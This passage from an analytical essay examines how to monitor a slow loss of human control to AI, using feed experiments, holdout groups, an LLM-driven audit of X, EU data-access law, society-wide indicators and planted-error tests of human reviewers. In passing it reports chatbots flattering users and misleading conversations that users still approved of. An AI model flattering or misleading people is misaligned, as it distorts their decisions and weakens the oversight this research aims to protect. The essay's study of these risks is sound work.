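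The complaints in April therefore led OpenAI to undo the latest step, but not the steps before it. Users also disagreed about what needed correcting. Some found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily use by 5% by the end of the year.

### Chatbot words in human speech

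Researchers have detected at least one change in people's language that nobody complained about. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024) analyses more than a million hours of recorded speech and finds that words ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve", "meticulous" and "boast", became abruptly more common in spontaneous speech after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) finds a similar pattern in more than 30,000 papers and 1,000 talks from machine learning conferences, where words such as "significant" became more common in both abstracts and talks.

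An experiment on individual users could easily have missed ChatGPT's effect on speech, because people who never use it can pick up "delve" from people who do. Comparing recordings from before and after its release captures the effect on both groups.

The method has no comparison population without ChatGPT, so other causes are possible, though it would be odd for so many of the words that ChatGPT uses unusually often to become more common at once by coincidence. Conference speakers may also have been repeating text that a chatbot helped them write, without changing how they normally talk. The larger problem is that the method would be hard to apply to more important changes. In this case, researchers knew which words to look for, when the change should have started and how people spoke before. If chatbots made people slightly more deferential or less willing to compromise, researchers would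 have no equally distinctive marker to search for. There is also little reason to think that people who now say "delve" would object to the change.

### What carries over from feeds

The small effects of feeds on political attitudes are weak evidence about what a chatbot could do, because a single conversation can have a much larger effect than any of the feed changes did. In ordinary use, chatbots may still have little effect on people's political views, mainly because few people bring up politics. But people do bring up relationships, health and money, and often ask the chatbot what to do, so an experiment on covert political remarks is weak evidence about a chatbot's influence in those areas.

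The feed experiments are more useful as a guide to method. Studies of chatbots also need random assignment, as the study of dependence shows, and follow-ups that last longer than a few weeks. Short tests of what users like failed on GPT-4o because immediate approval can rise while people become worse off, which is equally true of feeds. Averages are less informative for chatbots than for feeds, because chatbots can push different users in opposite directions or treat a vulnerable few differently from everyone else.

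The feed experiments mainly surveyed people's attitudes, which doesn't capture the tasks people hand to chatbots. Someone who lets a chatbot write every difficult message and make every plan may still answer questions about politics as they did before. *Gradual Disempowerment* is mostly about this kind of delegation. Measuring it would require recording which decisions people still make themselves and whether they could go back to making the others.

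## What monitoring could catch a slow loss of control?

A slow change, unlike ChatGPT's sudden turn to flattery, gives people no recent version to compare with, so somebody has to arrange the comparison beforehand. A working monitoring system needs five things:

- A baseline from before the system spreads. Researchers could tell that "delve" had become more common in speech only because they had recordings from before ChatGPT's release. It is hard to think of a similar record of how people made difficult personal decisions before they could ask a chatbot.
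- A comparison group that doesn't have the system, or has an older version. Otherwise nobody can tell the system's effects from those of a recession or an election.
- Outcomes that the researchers fix in advance. A team that tracks 20 unrelated outcomes and tests each at the 5% level has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one false alarm. A company that chooses its outcomes afterwards can report whichever ones look best.
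- Access to data for people outside the company, including a record of when the system changed. Meta altered its ranking during its own election study, and readers of the resulting paper didn't learn of it from the paper.
- A threshold that triggers action. Some of OpenAI's testers felt that something was off about the flattering model, but no rule turned that impression into a delay.

### Holdout groups and staged releases

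A holdout group is a random sample of users whom a company keeps on an older or simpler version of a system, sometimes for years. Its main advantage is that it can reveal the combined effect of changes too small to detect one at a time. Suppose a platform makes 40 changes to its ranking each year, and each moves some attitude by 0.001 SD in the same direction. A survey would need about 16 million people per group to detect the effect of one change. After three years, if none of the effects fade, the holdout group would differ from everyone else by 0.12 SD, and about 1,100 people per group would be enough to detect the difference.

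A long comparison can also give the opposite result from a short one, as happened when Facebook tested a feed that demoted clickbait less often.

An ordinary holdout group consists of existing users, whom earlier feeds have already affected. A company could avoid this by drawing the group from new users, and it could start a new group every year. By 2030, the groups started in 2027, 2028 and 2029 would show whether their difference from other users keeps growing or levels off, which a one-year experiment can't show.

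Holdout groups have two main weaknesses. The first is that an old ranking model gets worse as the news and people's interests change, so part of any difference between the groups comes from the old model being out of date. With chatbots this would be a serious problem, because many people stuck with a two-year-old model would switch to a competitor, and those who stayed would no longer be a random sample. The second is interference, which means that any effect that reaches the whole society also reaches the holdout group.

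A staged release can capture some of those wider effects. The company, or a regulator, gives a randomly chosen half of the regions the new system a year or two before the rest. Neighbours, local politicians and local newspapers then adapt together. Facebook's spread from college to college unintentionally followed a similar design, though the order was not random. But the comparison ends when the last region gets the system, so detecting an effect that takes five years to appear would require a five-year delay. Few companies with competitors would accept that unless the law required it of all of them.

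### Monitoring from outside the company

Outsiders can recruit a standing panel of volunteers, record their feeds with a browser extension and survey them every year. If the extension also rearranges the feeds of a randomly chosen half of the volunteers, the panel becomes a long-term experiment. Piccardi, Stray and their colleagues built extensions that could rearrange feeds. The panel would cover only people willing to install the extension, and only what they see on a computer.

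In a data donation, users download their own records from a platform and pass them on to researchers. These records can cover phone use and may go back years before the study began, so they can supply a baseline that nobody collected at the time. But a list of what someone watched or liked may not include the recommendations they ignored.

Automated audits need no volunteers, because the researchers run fake accounts. In older audits, these accounts followed a script, such as watching every video on one topic. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to control the accounts. They wrote 14 personas based on US census data and survey research on political types, and created 80 X accounts for each, or 1,120 accounts. From 5 November 2024, the day of the US presidential election, to 28 November,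 they scheduled each account to browse eight times a day for about ten minutes, half the time on the "For you" feed and half on "Following". For every post, GPT-4o received the persona and chose whether to like the post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. The study recorded more than 200,000 post views.

| Type of post | Share of the "Following" feed | Relative change in the "For you" feed (95% interval) |
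|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14% (9 to 20) |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23% (16 to 32) |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6% (−15 to 2) |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39% (14 to 70) |
| Polarizing | 14.0% | +32% (24 to 42) |

These changes are relative, so toxic posts went from 3.9% of the feed to about 5.4%. They are also averages, and the effects differed widely between accounts. The algorithm raised the share of toxic posts by 80% for left-leaning personas but made no significant difference for right-leaning ones. It raised the share of right-leaning posts by 22 to 25% for both groups, and cut left-leaning posts by 17% for right-leaning personas.

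Morosini's team also tested whether X treats people differently because of who they appear to be. Within each persona, 20 accounts had the standard profile, and three other sets of 20 had a different apparent age, gender or location. The instructions to the model stayed the same, so any difference had to come from the platform's response to the profile. Averaged over all personas, no effect was significant after correcting for the number of tests. But of 252 estimates for single personas, 26 were significant at the 5% level, about twice as many as chance would produce. Joint tests also rejected the hypothesis that the profiles made no difference. The same change of profile seems to have increased a type of content for some personas and reduced it for others.

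Morosini and colleagues call the analysis of single personas exploratory, which is fair given 20 accounts per condition. The overall pattern is more credible because Gauthier and colleagues recorded a broadly similar one in real users' feeds in 2023, when the algorithm also raised conservative posts by a larger proportion than liberal ones. The exact percentages are less reliable because all the accounts were new, the model had instructions to react to at least one post in five, and the weeks after an election are unusual. The intervals also rest on only 14 personas, so they may be too narrow.

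Researchers can repeat this method, which is its most useful feature for detecting slow changes. If they run the same persona every November, a change in its feed can't come from a change in the user. Comparing its two feeds then helps separate a new ranking from a change in what people post. This works only while the model behind the persona stays the same, and GPT-4o will not be available forever. A platform might also recognize the accounts and treat them differently. To avoid suspension, the researchers added human-like delays and matched each account's internet address to its supposed location.

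An audit of this kind measures only what the feed shows. The accounts have no opinions that the feed could change, and no considered wishes that it could depart from. So if an audit found that X shows more hostility each year, that would be a reason to survey real people, but it would not by itself establish that the feed influences them.

### What European law lets researchers see

Independent access to platform data has become harder to get. X withdrew its free research access in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for tracking public posts, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). The main attempt to reverse this trend is the European Union's Digital Services Act.

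The EU's Digital Services Act puts special duties on platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU's population visit each month. These companies must assess the "systemic risks" of their services, undergo independent audits, offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling and give researchers access to data, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026). Systemic risks include negative effects on civic discourse, elections and people's mental well-being. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for a breach. In August 2026, the Commission added ChatGPT to the services with these duties, classing it as a search engine because the Act has no category for large AI systems.

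The risk assessments and audits are public, and *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) introduces a searchable library of them. They are a useful record of what companies admit to, but each company assesses its own risks. To check the assessments, researchers need access to the underlying data through Article 40 of the Act.

Under Article 40, researchers apply directly to the platform for publicly accessible data, such as public posts. For data that only the company holds, they apply to a national regulator, which vets them and then requests the data on their behalf. Most of the large platforms have their European base in Ireland, so the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, usually makes the final decision. Its guide, *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, lists seven criteria, including independence from commercial interests, adequate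 data security and a commitment to publish the results free of charge.

The second route could in principle supply much of what long-term monitoring needs. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which sets out the procedure, gives examples of what researchers may request:

- what each user saw and how they reacted
- the data that a platform uses to personalize recommendations
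- the results of A/B tests
- logs of changes to content moderation systems

A log of that last kind might have shown outside researchers when Meta's emergency measures were in force. Under the regulation, commercial considerations also do not automatically justify refusing access. Companies must publish catalogues of the data they hold, so that researchers know what to ask for.

So far, the route has delivered very little. On 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened, the law professor Catalina Goanta and the computer scientist Anda Iamnitchi applied for TikTok data to study paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. The Irish regulator turned them down on 19 February 2026, close to the legal limit of 80 working days. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) reports that they failed five of the seven criteria. They couldn't prove that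 they were university researchers, because their documents were in a language the regulator doesn't accept.

By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications from researchers for data access, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). They had still not approved any by mid-September, according to a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, as reported in Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). Weller also described the companies' data catalogues as highly superficial and said researchers would still need data donations and scraping (automatic copying from web pages) alongside legal access.

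A slow start doesn't show that the law has failed. Goanta and Iamnitchi blame their rejection largely on their own preparation, and they defend strict safeguards for such sensitive data. They now see an application as a legal procedure that a whole university has to prepare, including its lawyers and security officers from the start. This preparation should improve the success rate, though it will favour large universities.

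The more serious problem for detecting slow change is that Article 40 covers only data that already exist. A company can answer a request by showing that it doesn't have the data, so nobody can obtain results from a holdout group that the company never kept. Researchers must also show that the period they ask for is necessary and proportionate to a particular project, a condition that suits a study of one election better than twenty years of routine measurement. A law aimed at gradual effects would probably have to require companies to run holdout groups and share the results.

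### Indicators for a whole society

All of these instruments follow one product at a time. If many systems take over many small tasks, each may pass its own test while people's overall influence shrinks. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose indicators for whole societies:

| Domain | Proposed indicators |
|---|---|
| Economy | Labour's share of GDP; a separate AI share; the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI; the amount AI systems spend without supervision |
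| Culture | The share of widely consumed content made mainly by AI; how common and how deep relationships between people and AI are; how well AI can move people emotionally or invent ideologies |
| Politics | How complex legislation is; the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security forces; how well voting and other democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes |

They also want to track links between the domains, such as the use of AI in lobbying, because influence in one can lead to influence in another.

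Labour's share of GDP has the best baseline of these indicators. In the United States it has stayed at around 60% for more than a century, so a fall to 50% would stand out. But the fall could have other causes, and there would be no comparison group to rule them out. Most of the other indicators have no historical data. The complexity of legislation is a particularly weak signal, since human lawyers can also write incomprehensible laws. Kulveit and co-authors leave open the difficult questions of where the tipping points are and how to distinguish AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence.

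A short online post, *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, addresses the second question. It objects that many proposed measures count how much people use AI without distinguishing empowering uses from disempowering ones. If programmers let AI write all their code, they may have lost control of their work, or they may be building things they could never have built before, and many people would see such heavy use as good news.

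The post suggests combining adoption figures with other evidence. Researchers could interview people who use AI in a given job, or ask them directly whether they feel less in control. They could test whether people can predict what the system will do, since an artist who can produce the picture they had in mind is more empowered than one who types prompts and picks the best result. They could also plant errors in an AI system's output and count how many its human reviewers catch.

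Planted errors are the most promising of these because they can settle a question that ordinary records can't. Suppose clerks in a benefits office review an AI system's decisions, and the share they overturn falls from 4% to 0.8%:

| | Decisions the AI gets wrong | Errors the clerks catch | Decisions overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 5% | 80% | 4% |
| After, if the AI has improved | 1% | 80% | 0.8% |
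| After, if the clerks have stopped checking | 5% | 16% | 0.8% |

The office's own statistics are identical in the last two cases, but if a manager secretly adds 50 wrong decisions, the clerks should catch about 40 in one case and 8 in the other. Repeating the test every year would measure how correctability changes over time, which hardly any of the research on feeds does.

A commenter on the post points out that planted errors mainly reveal failures that somebody expected. Reviewers may also spot a mistake but do nothing, because they fear liability or their organization is slow to respond. The manager could test for this inaction by checking whether the wrong decisions were corrected. Unexpected failures are harder to test for, since nobody can plant an error they haven't thought of.

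Self-reports are weaker evidence because someone whose judgment has shifted may still feel in control. Similarly, Claude's users tended to approve of conversations that seemed to have misled them.

Another approach is to measure how exposed a society is before anything goes wrong. A pilot index from 2026 scores how vulnerable 27 countries are to democratic backsliding that AI makes worse. It combines 117 indicators, only 29 of them specific to AI, under five headings: economic inequality, polarization, the information environment, splits among elites, and the state's capacity to regulate. Its rationale is that a loss of democracy may be harder to reverse than in the past, so small early triggers are more useful than measurements of harm afterward.

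That reasoning is sound, but the index depends heavily on how its makers combine the scores. If a country scores 90 on one heading and 40 on another, its ordinary average is 65, while its geometric mean, which penalizes imbalance, is 60. Switching to the geometric mean moves New Zealand from 10th place to 19th. The scores range from 86.2 for Denmark to 28.6 for China, which mostly reflects how democratic the countries already are. An index like this can help people decide where to look first, but a country's score could stay the same while its citizens lost influence.

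### Would people notice anyway?

Elaborate monitoring may be unnecessary if societies notice a gradual loss of control by themselves and resist it. The philosopher Petr Jedlička argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that writers on gradual disempowerment have overlooked this possibility. He says that their scenarios include only feedback that makes the risk worse, and that people in them don't reflect on what is happening, form movements or fight over it as society slides toward catastrophe.

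Jedlička thinks real societies behave differently because people respond to what they believe a technology means for them, as well as to what it does. A sound bank can fail if enough customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Similarly, people who expect AI to displace them may organize against it long before it could. Jedlička calls a sudden social break of this kind a "social singularity". The future would then be full of reversals and conflicts instead of one smooth decline.

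The criticism is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer "not necessarily". They expect resistance, but think competition will wear it down. They also warn that one remedy can create another problem. For example, a government that regulates what its citizens may see, to protect them from harmful AI-made culture, gains power over what they think. The disagreement is therefore about how strong the resistance will be. Jedlička makes a good case that people will resist, but not that they will succeed. In one of the paper's historical examples, the public recognized how much scientists had contributed to modern weapons, and the result was more money for military research.

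Societies have clearly noticed the harms of social media. According to Boutopoulou, Meta has agreed, subject to a court's approval, to default time limits and restrictions on late-night use for American teenagers, as part of a multi-billion-dollar settlement. Australia has barred children from major platforms, and the EU has passed the Digital Services Act. But these responses took well over a decade, and the harms that moved people most had identifiable victims, unlike a small loss of influence spread over a whole population.

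A society usually learns of a slow change through journalists, scientists and voters, and all three increasingly depend on the systems they would have to judge. News outlets need feeds to reach their readers, and voters get much of their political information from them. Research has come to depend on AI as well. The audit of X used language models both to play the users and to decide which posts were political or polarizing. Claude rated the conversations in the study of whether Claude disempowers people. The library of risk reports works by connecting to an AI assistant.

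The findings may still be right. Morosini and colleagues checked their classifier against 200 posts that they had labelled by hand, and checks like this help a field stay independent of AI. But 200 posts is a small sample for more than 200,000 views, and researchers will be more tempted to skip such checks as models improve. A monitoring system that relies on AI should therefore keep some measurements that people make without it, even if they are slower and cost more.

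Jedlička is probably right about changes that people can see and resent, such as losing a job. Changes that feel like convenience, or like one's own opinion, are less likely to provoke a movement. Noticing a change also helps only while people can still act on it. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that strikes and votes lose their force once institutions no longer need people, even an accurate warning may come too late for people to act on.

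### False alarms and missed ones

Early alarms have to rely on weak evidence, so some will be wrong. Suppose companies make 1,010 changes to feeds and chatbots in a year, of which 10 would slowly do serious harm and 1,000 are harmless. A sensitive threshold catches 80% of the harmful changes but flags 5% of the harmless ones. A strict threshold catches only 50% of the harmful changes but flags just 1% of the harmless ones. Each false alarm does 1 unit of harm, for example by delaying a harmless product for a few months.

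| Rule | Harmful changes caught | Harmful changes missed | False alarms | Total cost if a miss costs 10 | Total cost if a miss costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 0 | 10 | 0 | 100 | 200 |
| Strict threshold | 5 | 5 | 10 | 60 | 110 |
| Sensitive threshold | 8 | 2 | 50 | 70 | 90 |

The numbers are invented, but some of the pattern is general. When real harm is rare, most alarms are false even with a fairly accurate test. Here only 8 of the sensitive threshold's 58 alarms are real, so people would soon learn to ignore them. Still, either threshold is better than none, and the sensitive one is better than the strict one if a miss is more than about 13 times as bad as a false alarm.

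A second check improves the result considerably. Suppose every alarm from the sensitive threshold leads to another test with the same accuracy, and the errors of the two tests are unrelated. On average, 6.4 harmful changes and 2.5 harmless ones would then fail both tests. The total cost would fall to about 39 or 75 units, plus the cost of the 58 extra tests. To keep the errors unrelated, the second test should use a different instrument, because repeating the first measurement would tend to repeat its mistakes. For example, if a company's holdout group shows a difference, the second test could be a survey of an independent panel.

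The harm from missing a change depends largely on correctability. If people can still undo a harmful change next year, missing it now means a year of harm, and the next round of monitoring may catch it. Even with the strict threshold, monitoring would miss the same change three years in a row only one time in eight, if each year's result were independent. But if people can no longer undo the change, as when clerks forget how to judge a claim, catching it in the third year may be little better than missing it. Sensitive thresholds therefore make the most sense where correctability is already falling, and strict ones where a company can restore the old version overnight.

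A false alarm causes a delay that hurts the company, while a missed alarm mostly harms its users and the wider public. A company that sets its own alarm threshold therefore has a reason to set it too high, even if it means well. A regulator could set the threshold instead, before there are any results to argue about.
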